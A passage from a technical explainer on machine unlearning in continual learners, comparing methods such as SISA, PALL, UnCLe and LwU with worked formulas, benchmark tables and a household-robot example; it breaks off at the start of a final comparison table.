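A developer who knows which data people are likely to withdraw can group it in a few small shards. If ten kettle demonstrations are scattered at random among 20 shards, they end up in about eight of them, so deleting all ten means retraining about eight models. Putting all ten in one shard reduces that to one model, but the other 19 are then trained without any kettle demonstrations and will outvote the one trained with them.

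Voting is awkward for robots. If half the models steer left around a chair and half steer right, the average steers the robot into the chair. SISA also needs the rest of the shard's data for retraining, so *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* (Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein, 2025) rules it out for lifelong learning.

### A temporary copy for each doubtful task

CLPU-DER++, the method that Liu and colleagues built for their learn, keep and forget instructions, isolates tasks instead of shards. It builds on DER++, which stores the network's outputs along with the replay examples and trains the network to keep reproducing them. A permanent task goes into the main network. A temporary task gets its own copy of the main network, which the system later merges or deletes. For the household robot, a sequence of requests might go like this:

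| Request | What the system does | Networks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Learn permanently: evacuation routine | Trains the main network and stores a few examples | Main |
| Learn temporarily: carrying the kettle | Copies the main network and trains the copy | Main, kettle copy |
| Learn temporarily: folding laundry | Makes another copy of the main network and trains it | Main, kettle copy, laundry copy |
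| Learn permanently: setting the table | Trains the main network while replaying evacuation examples | Main, kettle copy, laundry copy |
| Keep: folding laundry | Trains the main network to reproduce stored outputs on laundry examples, replays the other permanent tasks, then deletes the laundry copy | Main, kettle copy |
| Forget: carrying the kettle | Deletes the kettle copy and the stored kettle examples | Main |

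The main network never trains on the kettle demonstrations, so the final request needs no retraining and takes about as long as deleting a file. The kettle copy could build on the evacuation routine because the main network already contained it, but nothing outside the copy could build on the kettle task.

The guarantee holds only if the system limits replay to examples from permanent tasks. Liu and colleagues' published algorithm replays examples from every task the system remembers, including temporary ones. Followed literally, it would train the main network on kettle examples while the robot learned to set the table. The experiments probably did limit replay to permanent tasks, because outputs on forgotten tasks stayed within the normal spread of models never taught those tasks in 92 to 100 percent of comparisons. For ordinary DER++ with the forgotten examples removed, the figure was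 zero on three of the four benchmarks.

Separation lowered accuracy slightly on easy tasks and more on harder ones. CLPU-DER++ scored 93.5 percent on a benchmark of scrambled handwritten digits, against 93.9 for DER++, and 63.9 percent on CIFAR-100, against 66.7. Starting each temporary copy from random weights lowered the CIFAR-100 score to 61.5, so the copies benefit from what the main network knows. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to merging, which can lose some of a copy's skill. But the test sequence they report never turns a temporary task into a permanent one, so it is unclear how thoroughly they tested merging.

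The obvious drawback is storage. A robot policy with three billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 6 gigabytes, so keeping a full copy for each of ten temporary tasks would take another 60 gigabytes.

The need for foresight seems to be a worse problem. Someone who teaches the robot to help with a medical treatment may know from the start that they will want the robot to forget it. But they wouldn't mark the kettle task as temporary, because they wouldn't expect its demonstrations to turn out to be dangerous. Once the system has merged a task, this method can't remove it. The owner could mark every task as temporary, but the robot would then keep a full network for each one.

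### Sparse subnetworks inside one network

Özdenizci and colleagues propose PALL, a method that makes every task removable without storing a full network for each. All tasks share one network of fixed size, and each task uses only a small fraction of the network's weights. A mask with one bit per weight records which weights belong to a task's subnetwork.

When a new task arrives, the system gives every weight an importance score and trains the scores and the free weights together. A mask selects the highest-scoring weights in each layer to form the task's subnetwork. These can include weights trained on earlier tasks, but the system can't change them, so the new task can use old knowledge without damaging it. After training, the system freezes the new subnetwork, resets all unused weights to random values and stores a few examples along with the network's outputs for them.

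Suppose the system trained weights 1 to 4 on the kettle task, then reused weights 3 and 4 for the laundry task and trained weights 5 to 7 on it. To remove the kettle task, the system deletes that task's mask and stored examples and resets weights 1 to 4. Resetting weights 3 and 4 damages the laundry task, so the system briefly retrains them on stored laundry examples. Weights 1 and 2 become free for new tasks.

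Özdenizci and colleagues tested PALL on 20 random sequences per benchmark, each with three deletions. They compared it with a separate network for every task:

| Benchmark | Accuracy: PALL | Accuracy: separate networks | Maximum size: PALL | Maximum size: separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 94.3% | 95.2% | 49 MB | 213 MB |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 72.4% | 73.2% | 107 MB | 813 MB |
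| Tiny ImageNet, 20 tasks | 62.1% | 61.7% | 34 MB | 413 MB |

Each deletion lowered accuracy on the remaining tasks by 0.4 to 0.6 points on average, and only 1 to 4 percent of the weights needed retraining. The damage grows with the number of deletions. After nine deletions on Tiny ImageNet, PALL scored 59.2 percent, compared with 62.1 percent for separate networks. Storing more examples for the repair helps, and raising the total from 200 to 1,000 increased accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 71.9 to 73.6 percent.

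Özdenizci and colleagues describe the removal as exact, but that seems too strong when tasks share weights, because exact unlearning allows no remaining influence from the deleted data. The system chose the laundry mask and trained weights 5 to 7 while the borrowed kettle weights were in place, and the stored outputs that guide the repair come from the same network. A robot that had never seen the kettle demonstrations would probably have ended up with a different laundry mask and different weights, though the remaining influence may be tiny.

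One of the paper's comparisons suggests a cleaner design in which the subnetworks share no weights, so deletion needs no repair or stored examples. With 100 tasks, this version scored 83.8 percent, compared with 86.1 with sharing and 86.8 for separate full networks. With 40 tasks, sharing raised the score by less than one point. For private tasks, giving up those few points seems worthwhile.

PALL needs the task's identity to choose a mask, and it removes only whole tasks. A robot could often infer the task from the owner's instruction. Removing the kettle task would discard the good grasp along with the dangerous carrying, though the owner could reteach grasping and carrying with a few better demonstrations.

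### Subtracting examples from a classifier

Ordinary training mixes examples together because each update depends on all the earlier ones. A simpler model can avoid this. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Exact Forgetting Services in Pre-Trained-Model-based Continual Learning*, use a frozen pretrained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called features. A single layer on top assigns the label, and a formula gives its best weights directly:

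$$W=\Big(\sum_j f_j^\top f_j+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}\sum_j f_j^\top y_j.$$

Here $f_j$ holds the features of example $j$, $y_j$ marks its correct label, and $\gamma$ is a constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. Each example adds one term to each sum, so the system can remove the example by subtracting its terms. It doesn't need the rest of the data, only a matrix $T$, which is the inverse in the formula. If $F$ and $Y$ contain the features and labels of the examples to forget, the update is

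$$T'=(T^{-1}-F^\top F)^{-1},\qquad W'=(I+T'F^\top F)\,W-T'F^\top Y.$$

Suppose there are three examples, each with a single feature equal to 1, with labels 1, 1 and 0, and $\gamma=1$. Then $T=1/4$ and $W=2/4=0.5$. Removing an example with label 1 gives $T'=1/3$ and $W'=\frac{4}{3}\times 0.5-\frac{1}{3}=\frac{1}{3}$. Fitting the two remaining examples from scratch gives the same answer.

This method is called analytic continual unlearning. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its weights and accuracy matched those of a retrained classifier. Removing 10,000 CIFAR-100 images took 12.7 seconds in total when split into 25 requests, and 18.2 seconds when split into 50. Huang and colleagues put full retraining at about 1.5 hours per request. Refitting only the top layer would presumably be much faster than full retraining, but it would require the retained data.

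With 5,000 features, the matrix $T$ has 25 million entries and takes up about 100 megabytes at four bytes each. Deleting a whole class without its original images requires a separate matrix for every class, which would take 10 gigabytes for 100 classes.

The guarantee also covers only the top layer. In these experiments, the frozen network was first fine-tuned on one part of the dataset, and all the deletions came from another part. The method can't remove anything that the frozen network learned from its pretraining or fine-tuning data. If those data included pictures of kettles, the network will still have features that distinguish kettles even after the label is deleted from the top layer. Huang and colleagues leave unlearning in the frozen network to future work.

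For a robot, the top layer could output speeds and joint movements instead of labels, and the same formula would apply. The manufacturer could then subtract a few seconds of bad carrying and keep the grasp from the same demonstration. But a single layer on fixed features may be too simple to control an arm well. The experiments described here did not test any of these designs on a physical robot.

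### Certified removal

To certify a removal, the developer adjusts the existing weights, calculates how far they could still be from the retrained ones, and adds enough random noise to hide the difference. If the distance is at most $g$, the standard deviation of the noise on each weight is

$$\sigma=\frac{g\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the limits in the definition of certified unlearning. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$, the noise is about 4.8 times the distance. Any given result may then be up to 2.7 times as likely as it would be after retraining, plus a tiny allowance. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this kind of guarantee for their purposes because the deleted data can still have a small influence.

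For learners that use the simple penalty on weight change, Hu and colleagues first consider ordinary forgetting as a removal method. If $s$ is the deleted task and $k$ of the retained tasks came after it, the influence of $s$ on the current weights is at most

$$\frac{L}{\lambda}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu+\lambda}\right)^{k}.$$

$L$ limits how steep the loss can be, $\mu$ is its smallest curvature, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $L=\mu=1$, a weak penalty of $\lambda=1$ gives a limit of 1 immediately after the task and 0.001 ten tasks later. A strong penalty of $\lambda=9$ gives limits of 0.11 and 0.039 at the same two points.

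A strong penalty therefore reduces how much a task can change the weights, but makes the change last longer. In this example, it leaves a larger possible trace than the weaker penalty from the fourth later task onward. If $\mu$ is negative, as it can be in neural networks, the bound grows with every later task and doesn't guarantee that old knowledge fades.

The best penalty for retention can therefore differ greatly from the best one for removal. Hu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error from continual learning. This limit does not go to zero even with unlimited data, because different tasks pull the weights in different directions. These results apply to specific methods and don't prove that every learner faces the same trade-off.

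A more accurate method stores how far each task moved the weights and the curvature of its loss around them. Suppose the kettle task raised one weight by 0.8, and two later tasks each halved what remained of that change. To delete the kettle task, the system subtracts the remaining 0.2. The calculation is exact if every loss is a simple quadratic and approximate otherwise.

In their CIFAR-100 test, Hu and colleagues trained a three-layer head on a pretrained network over 30 tasks, with deletions along the way:

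| Method | Total time | Peak GPU memory | Final distance from retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 951 s | 932 MB | 0 |
| Detailed curvature records | 269 s | 5,679 MB | 0.009 |
| One curvature value per weight | 284 s | 1,130 MB | 0.009 |
| One value per weight, older records discarded | 278 s | 1,114 MB | 0.045 |
| Ordinary forgetting | 261 s | 974 MB | 0.084 |

These distances apply before the system adds noise. With noise, the two methods that keep curvature records stayed close to retraining in accuracy. Ordinary forgetting was much more sensitive, since a loose bound on the distance forces the system to add more noise than necessary.

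The order of requests also mattered. With detailed curvature records, deleting the same tasks out of order roughly doubled the final error, because an old task's influence had already spread into the records of later ones. This is a practical problem because a manufacturer can't control the order in which customers send removal requests.

In the basic version, the system adds noise only to the published model. It keeps a noise-free internal copy for further training, and that copy may still contain deleted information. Hu and colleagues also offer a stronger version that covers the internal copy. A household robot that trains itself would need this version, because anyone who stole the robot would have the internal copy too.

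### What separation costs

| Method | Extra storage | Transfer between tasks | What someone must settle beforehand | Smallest removable unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | The training data and many saved sets of weights | None between shards | How to divide the data | One example |
| CLPU-DER++ | A full network per temporary task | From permanent tasks only | Which tasks are temporary | A task |
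| PALL | One bit per weight per task, plus stored examples | From any earlier task | Where one task ends and another begins | A task |
| Analytic continual unlearning | A large matrix, plus one per class for whole-class deletion | Through the frozen network | What goes into the frozen network | One example |
| Certified removal with curvature records | Records for each task | Through all shared weights | The strength of the penalty and the acceptable $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ | A task |

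Comparing accuracy across the papers would be misleading because their tests differ so much. CIFAR-100 alone is split into five, ten or 30 tasks, with and without pretraining.

For the household robot, a sensible compromise would be to freeze what the manufacturer taught it and store each chore learned in the home as a small adapter that shares nothing with the others. This is close to the version of PALL without sharing. Nobody would have to predict which chore will turn out to be unsafe, because the owner could delete any of them. The robot would learn somewhat less from related chores, so the owner might have to give a few more demonstrations. The results with image classifiers suggest that this loss can be small, but it may be larger for robots, because skills such as grasping may overlap far more than image classes do.

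Adapters would also make the manufacturer's own training data the hardest to remove. Anything private or unsafe in the frozen, shared model stays there until the manufacturer retrains or edits the model. The manufacturer should therefore keep customers' recordings out of that model unless it is prepared to do one or the other.

### What exact deletion leaves behind

Even exact deletion doesn't remove a habit that is also stored in other modules. If the same hurried person taught the robot to carry the kettle, a saucepan and a bowl of soup, deleting the kettle adapter leaves the habit of rushing in the other two. If the owner asks for hot water, the robot may bring it in the saucepan just as fast.

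Deletion can make the robot less predictable. If the system chooses an adapter by finding the closest match to an instruction, then once the kettle adapter is gone, a request for the kettle will activate something else, perhaps the skill for carrying laundry. The manufacturer needs to add a rule that the robot refuses when no suitable skill remains.

Knowledge can also pass from one part to another before anyone deletes it, for instance if the robot trained its saucepan skill on recordings of its own kettle trips. The system therefore needs to log which skills supplied training data for which others, so that whoever handles a removal request can trace where the knowledge went.

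After deleting a module, the manufacturer should test the remaining system in every situation in the forget set, using cold water, and release the new version only if it passes. If the robot still rushes, the habit has another source. The manufacturer can delete that source too if it is another adapter, but the shared model underneath has no separate part to delete, so removing the habit from it means changing weights that other skills also need.

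## Removing knowledge from shared weights

The most direct way to remove the hurrying habit from a shared model is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the kettle demonstrations, while gradient ascent adjusts them to raise it, so the model gets steadily worse at reproducing what the demonstrations taught it. The method is quick and needs only the forget set, but it tends to wreck the model's other abilities.

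### Why raising the loss does so much damage

Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $g_r$ the gradient of the loss on the retain set. An ascent step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta g_f$ to the weights. If the step is small, the retain loss changes by about

$$\eta\; g_f\cdot g_r.$$

In a model with two weights, where $g_f=(3,1)$, $g_r=(1,1)$ and $\eta=0.1$, the step raises the forget loss by about $0.1\times(9+1)=1.0$ and the retain loss by about $0.1\times(3+1)=0.4$. The retain loss rises because the two gradients point in similar directions. The gradients would probably be similar for the kettle too, since the demonstrations also taught the robot to grasp and lift, and it needs the same weights to lift a saucepan.

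Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. Classifiers usually train on the loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct answer. The gradient with respect to that answer's score has size $1-p$. It shrinks as ordinary training improves the model, but grows as ascent makes the model worse, from 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 to almost 1 when $p$ is near zero. Ascent therefore starts slowly and speeds up. This may be why Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Forgetting Knowledge Localization and Isolation for Continual Forgetting of Pre-trained Vision Models*, describe it as prone to both incomplete forgetting and model collapse.

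Yang and colleagues use a capped loss from earlier work. Training minimises $\max(0,\,B-L_f)$, where $L_f$ is the loss on the data to be forgotten, so it stops raising $L_f$ once it reaches the cap $B$. With ten classes, random guessing gives a loss of about 2.3, so a cap near that value would be sensible. They also replay some retained examples and edit only the layers that respond most strongly to the deleted data. They tested the method on a network that recognises 100 faces, removing 20 people in each of four rounds. Accuracy averaged 0.1 percent on the deleted people and 75.0 percent on the rest. On the people to be kept, the original network scored 73.1 percent and an earlier unlearning method called SCRUB scored 64.7 percent.

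Other unlearning methods can do similar damage in a continual learner. Adhikari and colleagues applied six of them to a sequence of image tasks. With all six, processing a request to remove one task sharply lowered accuracy on another task the system was supposed to keep.

One direct way to balance keeping and removing knowledge is to minimise the retain loss minus $\lambda$ times the forget loss. Vahedifar and colleagues tried this and found the result highly sensitive to $\lambda$. The conflict between the two goals differs from weight to weight, so no single value of $\lambda$ suits every weight. Four methods designed for continual learners aim to improve on this, either by giving training a safer target or by choosing more carefully which weights to change.

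### Copying a network that never learned the task

*A Unified Framework for Continual Learning and Unlearning* (Chatterjee, Chundawat and colleagues, 2024) presents UniCLUN, which trains the model to imitate a target instead of raising a loss. It uses distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. For a deletion, UniCLUN uses two teachers: the model as it was before the request and a random network that never learned the task.

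The deletion needs the examples to forget and a replay buffer of examples to keep. The student minimises

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{previous model}\,\|\,\text{student})+\omega\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{random network}\,\|\,\text{student}).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The weight $\omega$ is high for examples to forget, so the student copies the random network's outputs on those, and low for buffer examples, where it copies the outputs it gave before unlearning. The system also deletes the forgotten examples from the buffer.

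Suppose the student gives the correct class 90 percent probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, while the random network gives each class 10 percent. The divergence is then 1.76. It falls to zero once the student also gives each class 10 percent, and training then stops changing the student, whereas gradient ascent has no such stopping point. The random target makes less sense for a robot policy, because an untrained policy produces arbitrary movements.

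When the system learns a new task, the student trains on the new examples and the buffer together. Additional terms keep its outputs and internal features close to those of the previous model. A single objective covers both kinds of request,

$$\gamma\,L_{\text{learn}}+(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{unlearn}},$$

with $\gamma$ near 1 for learning and near 0 for unlearning.

Chatterjee and colleagues split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks. They trained a model on two tasks, removed the second, and then trained the model on the other three. Accuracy on the removed classes fell to between 0.1 and 0.3 percent and stayed there. The kept classes lost more accuracy from later learning than from the removal. With a buffer of 200 examples, accuracy on one class from the first task was 97.8 percent after the removal and 24.4 percent after the last task. With a buffer of 5,120 examples, it ended at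 91.4 percent.

However, a large buffer can make removal less complete. In a test with two removals, accuracy on one deleted class right after the request was 23.6 percent with the 5,120-example buffer and 0.1 percent with the 200-example buffer. Perhaps the extra examples keep the model closer to its previous version. In another test, with one class per task, accuracy on a class right after its removal was 34.5 percent with the smallest buffer and 71.0 percent with the largest. In both cases it fell below 1 percent once the model learned its next task. That delay would be unacceptable for an unsafe behaviour, because the robot would retain much of the behaviour until it learned another task.

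Later comparisons were less favourable to UniCLUN. Vahedifar and colleagues tested it on three datasets with two networks each, and average accuracy on deleted classes was still between 27 and 42 percent after unlearning. UniCLUN was a rival to their own method, and they limited how much accuracy any method could lose on retained classes, so it might do better with other settings.

### Generating noise instead of working weights

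Adhikari and colleagues propose UnCLe, a method that needs no old data to delete a task. It trains a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Each task has an embedding, a list of 32 numbers that the system learns along with the task. The hypernetwork turns the laundry embedding into the weights of a network that folds laundry, and the kettle embedding into the weights of one that carries kettles. The system stores the hypernetwork and the embeddings, and generates a task's network when required.

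Write $H(e_t;\phi)$ for the weights that a hypernetwork with weights $\phi$ produces from the embedding $e_t$. To learn task $t$, the system minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\beta}{t-1}\sum_{s<t}\big\lVert H(e_s;\phi^*)-H(e_s;\phi)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi^*$ is a frozen copy of the hypernetwork from before the task. The sum penalises any change in the weights that it produces for earlier tasks, so the system can protect those tasks without their data.

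Deletion works almost the same way. To remove task $f$, the system minimises

$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert H(e_f;\phi)-z_i\big\rVert^2+\text{the same penalty for the kept tasks},$$

where each $z_i$ is a fresh sample of random noise and $n$ is 10. The hypernetwork learns to produce noise for the deleted task and unchanged weights for the others. The first deletion takes 100 training steps, and later ones take progressively fewer, down to 20. Afterwards the system must also discard the frozen copy $\phi^*$, because it can still produce the deleted network.

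The number of noise samples matters. Suppose the hypernetwork produces a single weight and the samples are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.5. Their average is −0.1, so this step pulls the weight toward −0.1. The next step uses new samples with a different average, and over many steps the pull is toward zero. A network with weights near zero gives every class the same probability, which is what Adhikari and colleagues want.

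With one fixed noise sample, the hypernetwork memorises that sample, and accuracy on the kept CIFAR-100 tasks drops to 21.8 percent. Penalising the size of the generated weights directly keeps the kept tasks intact but leaves 34.4 percent accuracy on the deleted tasks. Averaging over ten fresh noise samples gives 62.7 percent accuracy on the kept tasks and 10.0 percent, the level of random guessing, on the deleted tasks.

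The main tests ran 15 learning and removal requests on CIFAR-100 and 30 on Tiny ImageNet, with ten classes per task. These are the average accuracies at the end:

| Method | CIFAR-100: kept | CIFAR-100: deleted | Tiny ImageNet: kept | Tiny ImageNet: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnCLe | 62.7% | 10.0% | 55.2% | 10.0% |
| Random teacher with replay | 61.8% | 14.6% | 52.8% | 15.7% |
| SalUn (edits the weights most relevant to the forget set) | 66.6% | 44.9% | 58.4% | 36.0% |
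| SSD (shrinks weights important to the forget set) | 43.3% | 10.0% | 39.8% | 10.4% |
| A separate network for each task | 63.1% | none left to test | 54.9% | none left to test |

UnCLe removed the tasks as completely as SSD while preserving far more of the others, and it nearly matched separate networks. Its removals also barely affected other tasks. On CIFAR-100, the changes in accuracy on the other tasks added up to 0.64 points per removal, compared with 7.5 to 33 points for the six other unlearning methods. Adhikari and colleagues also tested whether deleted tasks return during later learning.

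Removing tasks also helped the system learn new ones. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy on the tasks that UnCLe kept was 55.2 percent when it removed the others, and 50.5 percent when the same system learned every task and removed none. On two easier benchmarks there was almost no difference, which fits the explanation that removal restores plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, in a system with little capacity left.

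One of the paper's comparisons raises doubt about whether UnCLe removes a task's knowledge completely. In it, the researchers only replaced the deleted task's embedding with a random one. On five sets of small images, including digits and clothing, the resulting networks still averaged 80.9 percent on the deleted tasks. The knowledge was evidently in the hypernetwork and not in the embedding. UnCLe trains the hypernetwork to produce noise for one particular embedding, so a strict test would search for other embeddings that might still yield a network that can do the task.

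Like PALL, UnCLe can delete only whole tasks. It also works only if the system has used a hypernetwork from the start. The penalty requires the system to regenerate the weights for old tasks during training, which seems manageable for an image classifier but computationally demanding for a robot policy with billions of weights.

### One update for learning and unlearning

Huang and colleagues' system accepts requests to remove single classes or examples. They treat learning and unlearning as the same kind of problem, which is to find the weights that minimise the loss on all the data the system is supposed to have. A learning request adds examples to that data, and an unlearning request removes some.

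Their method, UG-CLU, describes the path between the old and new weights with a variable weight on each requested example. At each step, they assume that the current weights minimise

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)+\sum_j \varepsilon_j\,\ell(\theta;z_j),$$

where the $z_j$ are the examples in the request and each $\varepsilon_j$ is at least zero. When every $\varepsilon_j$ is 1, the requested examples count fully. When every $\varepsilon_j$ is 0, the result is the ideal retrained model.

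In the earlier carrying-speed example, three demonstrations move at 0.2 metres per second and one at 1.0. If the fast demonstration has weight $\varepsilon$, the best speed is $(0.6+\varepsilon)/(3+\varepsilon)$. Learning that demonstration raises $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, and unlearning it lowers $\varepsilon$ back to 0. As $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, the best speed falls from 0.4 to 0.31 and then to 0.2.

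The resulting update has four parts. In outline, it is

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,S\odot\big(a\,g_{\text{new}}-b\,g_f+g_r\big).$$

The $g_{\text{new}}$ term lowers the loss on new data, the $g_f$ term raises it on data to forget, and the $g_r$ term lowers it on data to keep. $S$ selects the weights that may change. Each request is for either learning or unlearning, so $a$ or $b$ is zero at any given time. Many earlier methods amount to using only some of these parts. Plain gradient ascent, for instance, uses only the $g_f$ term.

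Huang and colleagues also change how the size of an update is measured. Two steps of equal length can affect retained knowledge very differently, so UG-CLU measures a step by how much it changes the model's outputs on retained data. This measure uses the Hessian of the retain loss. If that loss curves 100 times more sharply along one weight than along another, the same gradient moves the sensitive weight a hundredth as far. Computing the full Hessian would take too much computation, so the method approximates its effect with a fast-changing and a slow-changing set of weights.

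UG-CLU needs the examples to be deleted and a replay buffer that represents all the data to be kept. If the buffer contains no examples of an evacuation routine, neither $g_r$ nor the Hessian can protect that routine. The theory also assumes that the weights are already at a minimum of the weighted loss. This doesn't hold for a continual learner that has partly forgotten its old tasks, because further training on those tasks would still lower the loss.

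Huang and colleagues built two benchmarks to test finer-grained removal, one for deleting categories from different tasks and one for deleting random samples. They report that UG-CLU balanced learning new knowledge, removing unwanted knowledge and retaining the rest across several datasets and network designs.

### Scoring and sorting every weight

The method of Vahedifar and colleagues, Learning with Unlearning (LwU), decides separately for each weight how to treat it. It gives every weight two importance scores, one for the data to keep and one for the data to delete. The score for weight $i$ is the average of the squared gradient,

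$$\phi^i=\text{average of }\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2,$$

over the retain examples or the forget examples. A high score means that small changes in the weight strongly affect the loss on those examples. Squaring prevents gradients of 3 and −3 from cancelling out.

An earlier attempt used the forget score alone, which couldn't distinguish weights used only for the deleted data from weights also used for retained abilities. Changing the highest-scoring weights damaged those abilities.

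The two scores also need a common scale, because the forget set is small and tends to produce large gradients. LwU divides each score by its own threshold, set so that only a chosen share of weights exceeds it. A weight belongs to one side if its scaled score there is above 1 and more than $m$ times its scaled score on the other side, where $m$ is the dominance factor. If a weight exceeds a threshold but neither side dominates, it is in conflict. If it exceeds neither threshold, it is spare.

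With thresholds of 2 for kept data and 4 for deleted data, and $m=2$, four weights might sort as follows:

| Score: kept | Score: deleted | Scaled scores | Zone | Treatment at deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 and 0.5 | Retain | Protect from the removal and from new tasks |
| 1 | 12 | 0.5 and 3 | Forget | Reset to a random value and free for new tasks |
| 6 | 8 | 3 and 2 | Conflict | Adjust cautiously |
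| 1 | 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Spare | Leave unchanged and available for new tasks |

The conflict weight has a higher raw score for the deleted data (8) than for the kept data (6), but after scaling, its score is higher for the kept data (3 against 2). It still goes in the conflict zone because 3 is less than twice 2.

After these edits, LwU repairs the retained abilities by distillation on a small sample of retained data. The teacher is the model from before the deletion, with the deleted classes masked out of its answers. If the teacher gives 60 percent to a deleted class and 30 and 10 percent to two others, the student trains toward 0, 75 and 25 percent. If the deletion covers only individual examples and no whole class, there is nothing to mask, so the teacher can't help with the removal.

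### Protecting retained knowledge with gradient projection

In the conflict zone, LwU raises the forget loss but first removes the part of the step that would affect the retain loss. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the projected step is

$$g_\perp=g_f-\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

For the earlier gradients, $g_f=(3,1)$ and $g_r=(1,1)$, the fraction is $4/2=2$, so the step becomes $(3,1)-2(1,1)=(1,-1)$. With $\eta=0.1$, the forget loss rises by about $0.1\times(3-1)=0.2$, and the retain loss changes by about $0.1\times(1-1)=0$. Protecting the retain loss weakens the removal. An unprojected step with the same $\eta$ would have raised the forget loss about five times as much. If the two gradients pointed in the same direction, the projected step would be zero and the conflict weights could contribute nothing to the removal.

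The retain loss stays unchanged only to first order, meaning for steps so small that its slope hardly changes along the way. Suppose that moving the two weights by $x$ and $y$ changes the retain loss by

$$x+y+\tfrac12(x^2+y^2).$$

The retain loss again has a gradient of $(1,1)$ at the start. A step of $0.1\times(1,-1)$ raises it by 0.01, and a full step of $(1,-1)$ raises it by 1. The full step increases the forget loss about ten times as much as the small one, but does a hundred times as much harm to retained knowledge. The system therefore has to take small steps and recalculate both gradients after each one.

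Projection can also miss harm to a single ability, however small the step, because the retain gradient is an average over the retained examples. Suppose setting the table has the gradient $(2,0)$ and the evacuation routine has $(0,2)$, so their average is $(1,1)$. The step $(1,-1)$ leaves the average loss unchanged, but it makes table setting worse and the evacuation routine better by the same amount. The step $(-1,1)$ is just as possible and would make the evacuation routine worse instead.

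LwU normally caps how far the conflict weights can move in total. When Vahedifar and colleagues lifted the cap in a CIFAR-10 test, each step was almost exactly perpendicular to the retain gradient, but the retain loss still rose by 0.17 over five steps. With the standard cap, the retain loss hardly changed, mainly because the conflict weights moved by only about two billionths of their overall size.

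### What does the work in LwU

On CIFAR-100, LwU reduced accuracy on the deleted class to zero with both networks tested. It took about 60 seconds on average across all kinds of deletion, compared with 701 seconds for retraining. To find out which steps mattered, Vahedifar and colleagues left them out one at a time. The figures below (lower is better) are differences from a retrained model in percentage points, averaged over accuracy on deleted data, accuracy on kept data and the success of an attack that guesses which examples the model trained on.

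| Version | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| No reset of forget weights | 13.6 | 27.8 | 27.2 |
| No repair by the old model | 7.3 | 13.4 | 5.3 |
| Ascent without projection | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| No ascent in the conflict zone | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Resetting the forget weights mattered most, even though they were never more than 0.16 percent of the network in these tests. Projection made almost no difference, and neither did the whole ascent step. For whole classes, the results suggest that clearing the few weights that belong purely to the forget set matters, though Vahedifar and colleagues added projection because they argue that clearing so few would achieve almost nothing.

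A test that mixed learning with deletion gave a different result. The network learned three two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, deleted one class and then learned two more tasks. Right after the deletion, accuracy on the deleted class was 5.8 percent with the full method and 5.2 percent without the reset. It was 96.0 percent without the repair step and 95.0 percent with a repair teacher that still included the deleted class. Nearly all of the apparent forgetting came from training the network to imitate a teacher that never predicts the deleted class. That looks more like suppressing an output than clearing knowledge from the weights, so the good results on whole classes may not carry over to a continual learner in the way the zones suggest.

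LwU also did poorly when the deleted data were only part of a class. On CIFAR-100, a retrained model scored about 24 percent on a deleted subclass, while LwU left accuracy at 50.0 percent with the small network and 74.3 percent with ResNet-18. Vahedifar and colleagues attribute this to the subclass sharing nearly all its important weights with the rest of its class. The kettle habit is similar, because carrying a full kettle fast is one way of carrying things.

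### Touch recordings from twenty people

Vahedifar and colleagues also collected data closer to robotics. Twenty people moved a virtual tool with a touch-feedback device while the device recorded commands and forces about 1,000 times a second. Each person performed five actions (staying still, pressing, tapping, moving through the air and dragging) for ten seconds each and repeated the sequence four times. The network had to recognise both the person and the action, which makes 100 classes, but it did not control a robot.

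The table gives the small network's accuracy on the deleted data. A good removal should match the retrained model's accuracy, which can be high if that model learns the same thing from the remaining recordings.

| Deleted data | Original model | Retrained model | LwU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's recordings of one action | 72.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| One of four repetitions of an action | 96.3% | 86.3% | 88.0% |
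| Individual samples | 99.5% | 78.6% | 97.4% |

LwU removed a whole action almost completely, and came close to the retrained model when removing a single repetition. When it was used to delete individual samples, the network's accuracy on them hardly changed. ResNet-18 showed a similar pattern, with 99.6 percent accuracy on the deleted samples, compared with 81.0 percent after retraining. None of the other methods solved sample deletion on these recordings either.

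This is probably because each person's movements are nearly unique. In common image benchmarks, a deleted picture usually resembles some of the retained ones, so a model retrained without it would still recognise it, and unlearning has to change little. A network trained on touch recordings may have memorised individual samples, and the unlearning method has to undo that memorisation specifically. This is a bad sign for unlearning in household robots, because their recordings of particular people in particular homes will probably resemble the touch data more than they resemble CIFAR-10.

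### What each method needs at deletion time

| Method | Examples to delete | Examples to keep | What else it needs | Smallest unit it can target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
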